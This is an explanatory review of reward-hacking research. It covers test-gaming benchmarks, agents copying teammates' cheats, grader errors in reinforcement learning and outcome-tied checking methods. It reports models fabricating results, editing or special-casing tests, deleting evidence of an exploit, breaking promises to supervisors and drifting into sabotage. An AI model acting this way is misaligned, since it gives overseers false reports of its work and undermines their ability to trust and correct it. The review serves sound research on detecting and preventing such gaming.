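Zhong and colleagues made it impossible to pass honestly by changing the tests of existing programming tasks to contradict the written descriptions. If a function should return 2 for some input, the altered test might require 3. The instructions told the model to prioritize the description over the tests, so every pass counts as cheating. On altered SWE-bench tasks with one wrong expected value, GPT-5 passed 76%. On similar tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems, it passed 2.9%.

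These rates apply only when there is no honest way to pass, so they don't predict how often GPT-5 would cheat on tasks it can solve. A low rate may partly reflect how hard the cheat is to write.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often 13 models used exploits on tasks that had an honest solution. The models did multi-step tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs, and they could read the grading scripts. On the standard tasks, exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek's R1-Zero. On harder versions, they ranged from 1.2% to 22.3%.

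In one task, R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a small prediction model. The checking script tested only whether a report contained three accuracy figures and whether a model file existed. R1-Zero read the script, made up plausible figures and submitted an empty model file. This passed the script's checks, but Thaman's separate grader caught the exploit by recomputing the results on hidden data.

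DeepSeek-V3, which was trained from the same base model as R1-Zero, had an exploit rate of only 0.6%. R1-Zero's later training was reinforcement learning, while V3's relied mainly on worked examples. This suggests that training against graders encourages exploits, although the two models' later training also differed in other ways.

All of Thaman's models date from 2025 or earlier. The newest measurement, *OWE-Bench* (November 2026), covers 14 models on long engineering tasks. It found exploit attempts in 38 of 2,912 runs (1.3%). One model, Argon, attempted exploits in 5.3% of its runs. If every model had the same number of runs, Argon accounted for 11 of the 38.

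### When exploits change the score

On *OWE-Bench*, the attempts hardly affected the scores. Only eight of the 38 attempts earned any credit, and setting those eight to zero lowered each model's average by at most 0.13 points. Argon, for example, wrote shortcuts for functions it expected the tests to use, but the shortcuts failed the hidden checks.

Leaked answers can have a much larger effect. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes another repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro, which blocks code-hosting sites and hides files left over from the tests. With the leaks blocked, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 of its failures became passes. Those 15 are a rough measure of how much results vary for other reasons, so most of the 186 passes probably depended on the leaks. If the run covered all 731 public tasks, the model's pass rate fell by about 23 percentage points.

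In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (July 2026), Shao, Chen and colleagues tried to measure how much shortcuts inflated scores on 15 benchmarks. They checked 2,385 recorded runs for a shortcut the agent could reach, evidence that the agent used it, and credit for the result. Where they could, they subtracted the score without the shortcut from the score with it. In five cases, the difference was between 0.45 and 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1.

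Those five cases are not typical. One is an empty submission that received full marks with no strategy from the agent, and another is a test the researchers built. All five happened to have a comparison available, so they show that inflation can be severe but not how large it usually is.

Of 960 runs on a set of science problems, 494 passed, and 331 of those passes were misleading. In most of the 331, the agent found the paper the problem came from and copied its solution. The headline figure of 67.0% is the share of passing runs that were misleading. As a share of all runs, it is about 34%. If none of the 331 would have passed honestly, the pass rate would fall from 51% to 17%, but some of them probably would have.

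Exploits also distort comparisons between models. NIST, which houses CAISI, points out that a loophole effectively penalises models that follow the intent of the instructions.

### What raises or lowers the rate

When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating on the altered SWE-bench tasks fell to almost zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original tasks. Letting models read the tests but not change them restored performance on the original tasks. It also stopped Claude Opus 4.1 from editing the tests, its most common way of cheating, but a model could still write code that recognised the test inputs.

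Thaman hardened the environment by removing files the agent didn't need, protecting the grading scripts and checking each step. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success barely changed (83.2% and 82.8%). Part of the drop was automatic, because opening a hidden folder of answers counted as an exploit and the hardened version had no such folder. The 6.5% is also higher than the 4.6% average of the 13 standard rates, perhaps because it includes tasks linked into longer chains.

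Instructions can matter just as much. Zhong and colleagues compared four prompts, telling the model in each not to modify the tests. With the loosest prompt, where they also asked it to pass all the tests, GPT-5 cheated on 92% of one set of contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks. With the strictest, where they told it to stop and explain any faulty test, it cheated on 1%, while o3 still cheated on 33%. Stricter wording had a smaller effect on the SWE-bench tasks, where GPT-5's rate fell from 66% to 54%. Letting GPT-5 stop and ask for human help then cut its rate to 9%, but this option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

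Models cheat more when honest work is harder. Thaman made tasks harder with more data, tighter limits and additional hidden checks, but left the shortcuts unchanged, and exploit rates rose for all 13 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate went from 0% to 1.8%, too small a change to mean much by itself. Rates also rose when Thaman linked tasks into longer chains, with a jump at the fifth step, the first whose result the agent couldn't check. A longer chain also gives the agent more chances to cheat, so some increase would occur even if the rate per step stayed the same. *EvilGenie* (2025) found far more cheating on ambiguous programming problems than on unambiguous ones.

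A low exploit rate in one setting is weak evidence of a low rate in another. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted exploits in 21 text games and found that a model's rate on one kind of exploit didn't predict its rate on others. Even two planted bugs of the same kind could produce very different rates because one was easier to find.

### Copying a teammate

Most of these studies test one agent at a time. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on how cheating spreads when agents can see one another's work. The agents received ImpossibleBench problems in which one visible test was wrong. They were told not to change, bypass or special-case the tests, and to write "ABORT" and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Agents in teams could open a shared record of their teammates' code, usually labelled "accepted" if it had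 passed the visible tests and "rejected" if not.

Seven percent of agents working alone cheated, compared with 33% of agents in teams during the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When lone agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, while 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated after Vaid removed it from their instructions.

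Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. This gap probably overstates the effect of seeing the cheat, because in a live team cheats are more likely to appear on problems where cheating is easy. To address this, Vaid planted one accepted cheat in the record, which raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the main model, and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so this result doesn't settle how Claude models behave in general.

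Agents seem to treat the "accepted" label as permission. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. But the example also shows agents a method that works, and they can still see that method after it has been rejected. A language model reviewed the cheats and rejected 171 of 172, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

Cheating carried over to new problems within a conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, respectively.

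Vaid also placed a single cheating agent in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours and none of it was labelled. On one problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Warnings from honest agents held it to 12%. On another problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so how far cheating spreads depends heavily on the task.

Fourteen of the 17 experiments used only GPT-5.6 Luna, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. The results are strong evidence that an accepted cheat can spread under these conditions, but they don't show how often a first cheat appears in agent teams doing ordinary work.

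### Every rate depends on the detector

Someone, or some program, has to decide which runs count as exploits, and the studies do this in different ways.

| Study | Models | Tasks | Measure and result | Who confirmed the exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | None; BenchJack built the exploits | 10 agent benchmarks | Hackable share: nearly all tasks on 9 of 10 | The benchmarks' own graders, which accepted them |
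| METR, cited by Wang and colleagues | o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | METR's evaluation tasks | Exploit rate: over 30% | METR |
| Zhong and colleagues | 8 | Programming tasks with contradictory tests | Exploit rate when honest success is impossible: 1% to 92% for GPT-5, depending on the tasks and the prompt | Nobody; every pass counts |
| CAISI | 5 | 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks | Successful exploits: at most 1.0% per model | A language model, then people |
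| Thaman | 13 | Multi-step data and programming tasks | Exploit rate: 0–13.9% (standard), 1.2–22.3% (hard) | Fixed rules, with 100 runs checked by hand |
| *OWE-Bench* | 14 | Long engineering tasks | Exploit rate: 1.3%; inflation: at most 0.13 points | Language models, then people |
| Shao and colleagues | Several, mainly Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 agent benchmarks | Inflation: 0.45–1.00 in five cases | A language model, tested on 74 hand-labelled runs |
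| Vaid | 6, plus 2 small open models | Programming tasks with one faulty test | Exploit rate: 94% after seeing an accepted cheat, otherwise 4% | A program, then language models |

When people check every case a detector flags, they remove false alarms but don't find the exploits it missed. CAISI acknowledges that its search may have missed some. Zhong and colleagues tested language-model monitors on runs known to contain cheating. The monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheats on the short LiveCodeBench problems, but 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks, which involve many files. If a review of real software work caught the same share as on SWE-bench, the true number of cheats would be roughly 1.5 to 2.5 times the number it found.

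Thaman checked 50 runs that the rules hadn't flagged and found no missed exploits, but a sample of 50 can't rule out exploits in up to about 6% of unflagged runs, which is as high as the average exploit rate in the study. The rules also look for known tricks and could miss new ones.

Studies also define exploitation differently. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) separates reward hacking from the broader category of *unearned passes*. In one run, an agent knew how the correct output should begin and invented a constant that produced a match, which counts as reward hacking. In another, an agent put its tests in the wrong file and passed anyway, which is an unearned pass but not reward hacking. An incomplete patch, like some that TestJack found, can also pass without any attempt to game the tests. On the same runs, a study that counts every unearned pass will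 report a higher rate than one that counts only deliberate shortcuts.

Models can also remove the evidence. Wang and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on Claude Mythos Preview that describes the model deleting an exploit after running it. A reviewer who looked only at the final files could easily miss the exploit.

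## What does a model learn when it is trained against such a check?

Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more likely, so a model that finds an exploit during training can learn to repeat it. Whether it does depends on the kind of error the grader makes. Random errors mostly slow learning. If the model can reliably trigger a false accept, it may stop learning or lose the skill, although a careful experiment with leaky programming tests found almost no harm.

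The usual method is *group-relative* training, which DeepSeek used for R1. The model writes several answers to one question, and the grader scores each of them. Each answer's *advantage* is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The algorithm makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model writes four answers and only the first is correct. A perfect grader scores them 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the advantages are +1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. If the grader also accepts the second answer, the scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages become +1, +1, −1 and −1. The algorithm then reinforces the wrong answer as much as the right one. If all four answers pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

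### Random errors shrink the signal

Let ρ⁺ again be the false-accept rate and ρ⁻ the false-reject rate. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 with probability 1 − ρ⁻, and a wrong answer earns it with probability ρ⁺. The average gap between them is

J = (1 − ρ⁻) − ρ⁺ = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

With a perfect grader the gap is 1. Subtracting the group's average removes anything that raises all the scores equally, so this gap is all that tells the algorithm which answers to prefer. Random errors therefore multiply the learning signal by J. (Dividing by the standard deviation adds a second factor, which depends on how much the scores vary.)

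For the language-model judge in the MATH-500 study, J = 1 − 0.336 − 0.162 = 0.502. If the judge's errors were random, a model trained against it would get about half the signal that a perfect grader provides. For the rule-based checker in the same study, J is 0.896.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this does over a whole training run. If p is the share of a model's answers that are wrong, η is a learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the scores, then in their simplified model p changes at the rate

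dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

Every term on the right side of the formula except J is positive or zero, so the sign of J sets the direction of change. When J is positive, wrong answers disappear, and a smaller J only slows this. When J is zero, the model drifts, and when J is negative, wrong answers take over. The formula also gives no change when p = 1, because a model that never produces a right answer has none to reinforce. A 3-billion-parameter model trained to write Python with deliberately corrupted rewards gained or lost accuracy depending on the sign of J, as predicted.

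Models can tolerate a lot of this noise. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that flipped the reward on 40% of questions, which left J at only 0.2. The model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% under clean rewards.

But even when errors are random, J alone doesn't determine the result. In the same experiment, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, although J was 0.4. The kind of error also matters. At J = 0.3, Rad and colleagues' model scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejects and 14.6 when most were false accepts, against 20.8 with a clean grader. Part of the reason may be the σ in the formula. When a model fails on most questions, a grader that accepts many of its wrong answers produces more varied scores, which weakens the signal. For a model that is right 20% of the time, a grader with 70% false rejects and no false accepts gives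 J/σ = 1.26, and one with the two rates swapped gives 0.70.

### Errors that a model can trigger

All of this assumes that the grader's errors depend only on whether an answer is right. Most real errors are *systematic*, meaning that they depend on some property of the question or the response, such as a format, a keyword or the size of the reference answer. The tolerance that Xin found causes a systematic error because it passes 10,001 for 10,000 every time. A systematic false accept is *exploitable* if the model can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

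Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared these kinds of error directly in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answers a program can always verify, and gave the grader one deliberate fault at a time. The table shows each model's accuracy on 500 new sums.

| Fault in the grader | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
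| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of all correct answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common LaTeX mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any reply containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any reply containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

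The 85.6% and the 0.6% come from separate runs of the same starting model. Accuracy in the "python" run fell from 20.6% to 0.6% and never reached 85.6%.

When the grader checked for "python", the models learned to write Python-like code followed by a block of supposed output, rather than just adding the word to their usual answers. They couldn't run the code, so they made up the number in the output. When the grader checked for "Certainly", they opened with that word and then mostly did the sum correctly. But because every such reply passed, right and wrong answers soon received nearly the same reward. The same thing happened when the grader accepted near misses. By about step 50 it was accepting almost every wrong answer, and progress stalled.

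Systematic false rejects did much less damage, because a model can learn to avoid whatever triggers them. In the most extreme test, the grader rejected every reply in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to pad its replies with repeated words that confused the language detector. Both then learned arithmetic. False rejects still hurt performance in practice. Gupta and Joshi report that models scored 51.8 when trained with an ordinary rule-based maths checker and 54.5 when TinyV recovered some of the correct answers the checker had rejected.

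### Which triggers take over

Egashira and colleagues use two quantities, both measured before training, to explain why "python" ruined the model while "Certainly" only held it back. The first is how often the model already produces the trigger. The second is the trigger's *conditional advantage*, which is the average advantage, according to a perfect grader, of the replies that contain it. It does not depend on how much reward the trigger earns from the faulty grader. It is positive if replies with the trigger tend to be right more often than the rest, and negative if they tend to be right less often.

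To test this, they trained about 60 more models, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of the phrases illustrate the pattern:

| Trigger phrase | Share of replies before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

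The model rewarded for using "Reason step by", a phrase from the instructions, ended up repeating the instructions without answering. "Let me verify" was initially about as strongly associated with incorrect work but only half as common, and it disappeared before training could reinforce it. A phrase associated with correct work spreads even if it starts out rare, and accuracy then levels off.

A trigger is harmless if the model never produces it. The fault had no effect on training when the researchers started from an instruction-tuned Qwen model that never wrote "python". The same model was much more sensitive to numerical tolerance. Its training collapsed at nearly every tolerance they tried and levelled off only at one part in ten thousand, the tolerance in the checker that Xin audited.

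Gupta and Joshi also made the "python" trigger unreliable. When it worked 80% of the time, training was slow but did not fully collapse, and when it worked half the time, neither model learned to use it. They attribute this to a low conditional advantage, but that can't be right, since a perfect grader's verdicts don't change with the reliability of the trigger. More likely, answering honestly earned more reward. A wrong answer with a trigger that works half the time earns 0.5 on average, and a model that gets most sums right earns more than that without the trigger. In the 80% case, Qwen started to collapse but recovered after about 100 steps, which fits this explanation.

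The overall false-accept rate at the start of training is a poor guide to how much damage a grader will do. A grader that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct value made fewer errors at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but it did more damage, probably because it trained the model to guess consistently too high or consistently too low.

Using a perfect grader on one step in ten was enough to turn most plateaus into delays, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases the model kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work.

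These results come from small models, planted faults and a single kind of sum, although a 32-billion-parameter model behaved the same way. Unplanted faults have produced similar collapses. For example, Huang and colleagues' model learned to reply with a single brace.

### Leaky tests that did little harm

The best evidence on the other side comes from ordinary programming tests. MBPP, a benchmark of short Python functions, has about three tests per task, and a later project added about a hundred more. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) compares two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model, one trained on the original tests and the other on the added ones, with everything else the same. Zhang repeated this with five random seeds, and chose the main comparison and the largest acceptable difference, 1.5 points, before running it.

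The copy trained on the original tests received 8.37 percentage points more reward than the other copy. On 292 new tasks, all graded with added tests, it scored only 0.20 points lower, and the upper bound on the gap was 0.75 points. The gap also stayed within the 1.5-point limit for two other model families.

The original tests did reward wrong programs. On the training tasks whose original tests had let wrong programs through in an earlier check, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the added tests, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 such programs and judged 47.6% to be truly wrong. Many of the rest failed because of faults in the added tests. The share judged wrong began at 68.8% and fell twice as the review found more faulty tests, which is a good reason to distrust any count of wrong programs that relies on a stricter test suite alone.

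But the models didn't learn to exploit the leak. False accepts made up about the same share of rewarded programs at the end of training as at the start, and training twice as long didn't change this. The untrained models were already making the same mistakes. On the task with the largest persistent leak, the 55 wrong programs that earned a reward were all different, so the model had not settled on a single trick. Zhang concludes that the tests rewarded errors the model was already making and did not teach it new ones.

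This is partly because a correct program and a wrong one that passes get the same advantage when they are in the same group, so the algorithm doesn't favour the wrong one. If every program that passes in a group is wrong, the algorithm reinforces only wrong programs. This happened in 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one pass.

Another difference is that "Python" worked on every sum in the arithmetic experiments, so a model that learned it once could use it everywhere. A wrong program that passes three tests for one function is no use on the next. This is probably the main reason the two results differ, though neither study tested it.

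Both copies improved by only about two points on the new tasks, so a loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of the gain. The models were small and the main runs lasted 400 steps. This experiment can't rule out that a larger model would find a way past weak tests that works on many tasks, such as recognising the test inputs.

### Almost every study uses a Qwen model

After reviewing 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm from a grader's errors depends less on how common they are than on whether the model can find and reproduce them. This fits both sets of results above, as well as a study of logic puzzles in which models learned to list the answer for each case instead of finding the rule. A check that renames the objects can block this shortcut.

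Error rates still matter within each kind of error. In one reviewed study, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made the model worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. In another, replacing 10% of the reference answers with the model's own wrong answers lowered its score by 1.5 points, and replacing all of them lowered it by 9.8.

The survey's most important warning is that few results rest on evidence from outside Alibaba's Qwen family of models. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from that family, though some of them used other models as well.

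Qwen models can improve even when rewards carry no information about correctness. In one experiment, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. One possible explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could complete 54.6% of them, whereas Llama 3.1 8B could complete 3.8%. Researchers still disagree about the cause. If a Qwen model's MATH-500 score doesn't fall after training with a bad grader, the result may therefore reveal little about the grader.

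Some model families may also be harder to train into cheating than others. In a study that let models overwrite their own tests, Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated even after training on examples that included cheating, while two Qwen models quickly started cheating.

### Does the habit spread?

That study also shows one way a habit can pass between models. The researchers first trained six models on worked examples, only 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six then began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Without the examples, two of eight models learned to cheat, and their performance levelled off. Rajan's finding that about 7% of the examples in one public training set were wrong fixes looks more serious given this result. But many of those were honest mistakes, and nobody has tested whether they have the same effect as examples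 of cheating.

More worryingly, a model that learns to cheat its grader may also learn to misbehave in other ways. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that this had happened in coding tasks from the company's own training. They gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on tasks where cheating earned reward. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users, pretend to share its developers' aims, and attempt sabotage, although the training rewarded none of these.

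When the researchers told the model during training that exploiting the grader was acceptable, it still cheated, but the other misbehaviour largely disappeared. So whether cheating spreads into other misbehaviour seems to depend on how the model interprets the cheating, as well as on the reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this remedy partial because later work found that it can have unwanted side effects. The experiment shows that cheating can spread into worse behaviour, but the model had been told about the cheats in advance. As Zhang notes, a wrong program that passes weak tests usually looks like an honest attempt, so the model may have no sense of cheating that could spread.

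Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied whether a model learns to do what its users want or whatever it thinks the grader will reward, which they call *reward-seeking*. As long as the grader rewards what the users want, the two kinds of model behave identically. To tell them apart, the researchers trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set said that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other said the reverse. The model is reward-seeking to the extent that the copies then behave differently, each favoring what its documents said the grader rewards.

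Researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to break a promise to its supervisor to finish a task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had read that the grader rewards completion, and 9% if it had read that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also leaned further towards the style the grader supposedly rewarded, in details such as quotation marks.

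The late version broke its promise about 87% of the time even before it read any documents, so the documents about completion did not make it less honest. But a belief about the grader could now make it honest, which it could not do before.

The method assumes that the documents change what a model believes and don't simply train it to act a certain way. Later versions of the model might also just absorb documents better. There is good evidence against this second possibility, since the effect changed little over the run when the documents set users against developers and left the grader out. However, the results come from one training run of one model, before the safety training that a released model would get.

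They also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had been trained to cheat on tests. The documents shifted its behaviour towards the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. Cheating and reward-seeking therefore seem to be linked. But a perfect grader would not necessarily prevent reward-seeking, because a model that aims to satisfy it would still get full marks.

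*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology to try to predict which traits will spread during training. The equation links the change in a trait's average level to its covariance with reproductive success, which the paper replaces with reward. If the two accepted answers in a group of four both begin with a list and the two rejected ones don't, training makes lists more common even though the grader doesn't check for them. In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each, traits increased if they correlated positively with reward and declined if they correlated negatively, although the reward formula didn't include them.

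Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a formal framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. The aim is to identify which pressures spread harmful traits, so that developers can deal with the cause. *Physics of RL*, an essay based on a toy model, predicts that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In the model, reward-seeking that is very rare at first can dominate after training on a wide enough range of tasks.

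A trick that exploits one grader earns reward only on that grader's tasks, while the habit of working out what a grader rewards is useful on every task. If this is right, adding more kinds of task to training would make narrow tricks less rewarding and reward-seeking more so. The prediction assumes that the model can work out what each grader rewards, and so far the direct evidence that real training runs move in this direction comes mainly from o3.

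## How can a check be tied to the outcome instead of its wording?

Training rewards whatever makes a grader report success, so the grader's verdict should depend on the outcome. One objection is that every grader checks some sign of the outcome, so none can check the outcome directly.

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built a toy example in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. A short Python program puts a diamond in a vault, runs some code that may remove it, and then measures how shiny the contents are, how hard they are, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one version the diamond is gone, but the vault holds a rock of the same hardness, and other code has overwritten the shine reading and the description, so all three measurements still indicate a diamond. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*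 describes a physical version, in which someone tampers with the cameras that watch a real diamond. Adding more cameras doesn't help if the same person can tamper with those too.

Every grader relies on some sign of the outcome, as the objection says, but some signs track the outcome much more closely than others. To check whether the diamond is really there, Roger and colleagues look for a diamond object in the vault's list of contents. That is also a sign, but removing the diamond changes it, while rewriting the vault's description does not.

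This suggests a test with two parts that a grader can pass or fail:

- Its verdict should change when the outcome changes.
- Its verdict should stay the same when only names, format or route change.

A *referent-level check* accepts a response only if it achieves the intended outcome, and accepts every response that does, however it is worded. A grader that looks for "Your flight has been booked" fails the first condition, because the message can appear without a reservation. A grader that rejects "0.5" when the expected answer is "1/2" fails the second.

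Both conditions come from software testing. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) applied them to language models and calls them directional expectation tests and invariance tests. Neither needs a labelled answer, because the tester only has to know how two verdicts should relate. Xin applied the second condition to maths checkers by rewriting correct answers without changing their meaning.

It is hard to decide which changes affect only form. Ludwick and Hsiao (2026) point out in *SANE* that formatting shouldn't affect a judge of factual faithfulness but may well affect a judge of professionalism. Extra detail should lower a score for concision and may raise one for coverage. Their software therefore uses each judge's instructions to generate suitable changes. For a toxicity judge, it added a belittling sentence with no swear words to a neutral summary, a change that should not lower the toxicity score.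 Across five kinds of judge, the software produced 108 suitable kinds of change, compared with seven from a fixed library.

Such tests can show that a grader is bad, but passing them gives only some confidence that it is good, because the grader may still fail on a change that nobody tried.

### Renaming the trains

Finding a rule from examples is a hard case, because a correct rule can take many forms and a useless answer can give all the right results. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models descriptions of toy trains and asked for a rule that explains which ones go east. Their smallest example has two trains:

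| Train | Car | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| train0 | red | east |
| train1 | blue | west |

One good answer is "a train goes east if it has a red car". A model can also answer "train0 goes east, train1 goes west", which repeats the facts it was given without explaining them.

The grader applies each answer to the trains and checks the directions it gives. Comparing the answer with a stored rule wouldn't be enough, since the same rule can be written in many ways. Both answers get both trains right, so both pass.

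*Isomorphic Perturbation Testing* checks the same answer a second time, on a problem that has different names but is isomorphic (has the same structure). The grader renames train0 to t1 and train1 to t2, gives the cars new names, and leaves the colours and directions alone. The rule still sends t1 east because t1 has a red car, but the list fails because it contains nothing about t1. An answer that passes with the old names and fails with the new ones counts as a shortcut. The model answers only once and never receives the new names, so the test works on commercial models whose reasoning is hidden.

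Some answers have the form of a rule but only list names. On one problem, GPT-5 answered that a train goes east if it has car0_1 or any of several other named cars, up to car10_1. This answer fails when the cars are renamed.

The benchmark has 1,000 tasks. The table combines Helff and colleagues' results with average accuracies from their *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard*. A task counts as solved only if its answer passes after renaming.

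| Model | Reasoning effort | Shortcuts | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | low | 0 | 54.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | medium | 32 | 67.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | high | 84 | 79.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | medium | 368 | 47.0% |
| GPT-5 | not stated | 4 | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | none | 0 | 32.2% |

(Helff and colleagues give 84 in their text, but the counts in their results table add up to 83.)

The ordinary check would have counted the shortcuts as successes, giving GPT-5 Nano a score of about 84% and GPT-5 about 82%, although GPT-5 found a real rule far more often. Most shortcuts came on the harder tasks. At high effort, GPT-5-mini produced about 70% of its shortcuts on the hardest quarter of tasks.

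Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained with automatic rewards, since they found none in the other models they tested. The evidence is mixed. They had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and OLMo-3 32B, an open model with such training, produced no shortcuts. Its successor, OLMo-3.1, had more of the same training and produced 13. On the leaderboard, 30 of 56 model settings have no shortcuts, including Gemini 3 Flash, which solved 80.8% of the tasks.

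GPT-5 Nano's shortcut count rose from 70 at low effort to 368 at medium, then fell to 325 at high, so more effort doesn't always mean more shortcuts.

Helff and colleagues got more direct evidence of the cause by training two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, one with the ordinary check as its reward and the other with the renaming check. They scored both copies with both checks, out of a maximum of 10. For the copy trained on the ordinary check, the two scores rose together until about step 250. Its score on the ordinary check then kept rising while its score on the renaming check levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points. For the copy trained on the renaming check, the gap stayed near zero.

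So training with the weak check led the model to list names, and renaming prevented it. But this was one run of each kind, with a small model and a single type of puzzle. Renaming can't catch every kind of list. A model could describe each eastbound train in full ("one red short car and two blue long ones, or...") without using any names, and that answer would pass both checks, so it wouldn't show up in the gap between the scores. Testing the answer on new trains would catch such a list.

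The method is easy to adopt for these puzzles because the public dataset includes both checking programs, according to *Isomorphic Perturbation Testing (IPT)*, an online version of the test. It is harder to extend to other subjects, because names in a logic puzzle are arbitrary, while a history question about Napoleon becomes a different question if he is renamed. The most similar method also tests logic. *LGMT* (2026) renames the objects and properties in a question and checks whether the model's answer changes.

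### Fresh inputs and a trusted program

The program that memorised the squares of 2, 3 and 10 would fail if the grader tested it on 5. To test programs on many new inputs, a grader needs the right output for each one. A *reference implementation*, a trusted program that already does the same job, can supply these outputs.

In Multi-step SWE, Zeng and colleagues set chains of long programming tasks, one of which follows the development of turso, a database engine. The grader can run the same hidden tests on the agent's program and on the standard version of SQLite, an established database program, and compare the results. Agents get some public checks to confirm that they have understood the task, but most graders score them on different cases.

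Hidden inputs may not be enough if the grader repeats them. Another task is to speed up BoringSSL, a library of encryption code. When Zeng and colleagues attacked their own graders, they found that a program could store its correct outputs and return them when an input repeated, instead of redoing the calculation. This made one function appear 194 times faster, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. The grader now changes the input on every timed call.

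Slightly changing a suspicious input often exposes a memorised answer. In the audit method that Yao and colleagues developed for TestJack, the auditor looks for code that singles out the exact values used in the tests, then tries slightly different values.

Random inputs are much worse at finding rare faults. If a program is wrong on a share q of inputs, the chance that n random inputs all miss the fault is

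(1 − q)ⁿ

If a program fails on 1% of inputs, a test with 300 random inputs will miss the fault about 5% of the time. If it fails on only one input in 100,000, the same test will miss the fault 99.7% of the time. A program that only looks up memorised answers fails on almost every new input, so fresh inputs expose it immediately, but someone still has to think of the unusual cases that trigger rarer faults.

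The method also depends on the reference. If the grader requires identical output, it can reject a good program for not copying the reference's quirks, as happened with the 42-character limit in pytest. In some tasks, even matching the reference perfectly isn't enough. One of Zeng and colleagues' tasks was to build a version of a tool called protoc. An attack hid the official protoc in a compressed file and ran that instead. It behaved correctly, but the task was to write a new program, so the graders also scan the agent's files for the original code.

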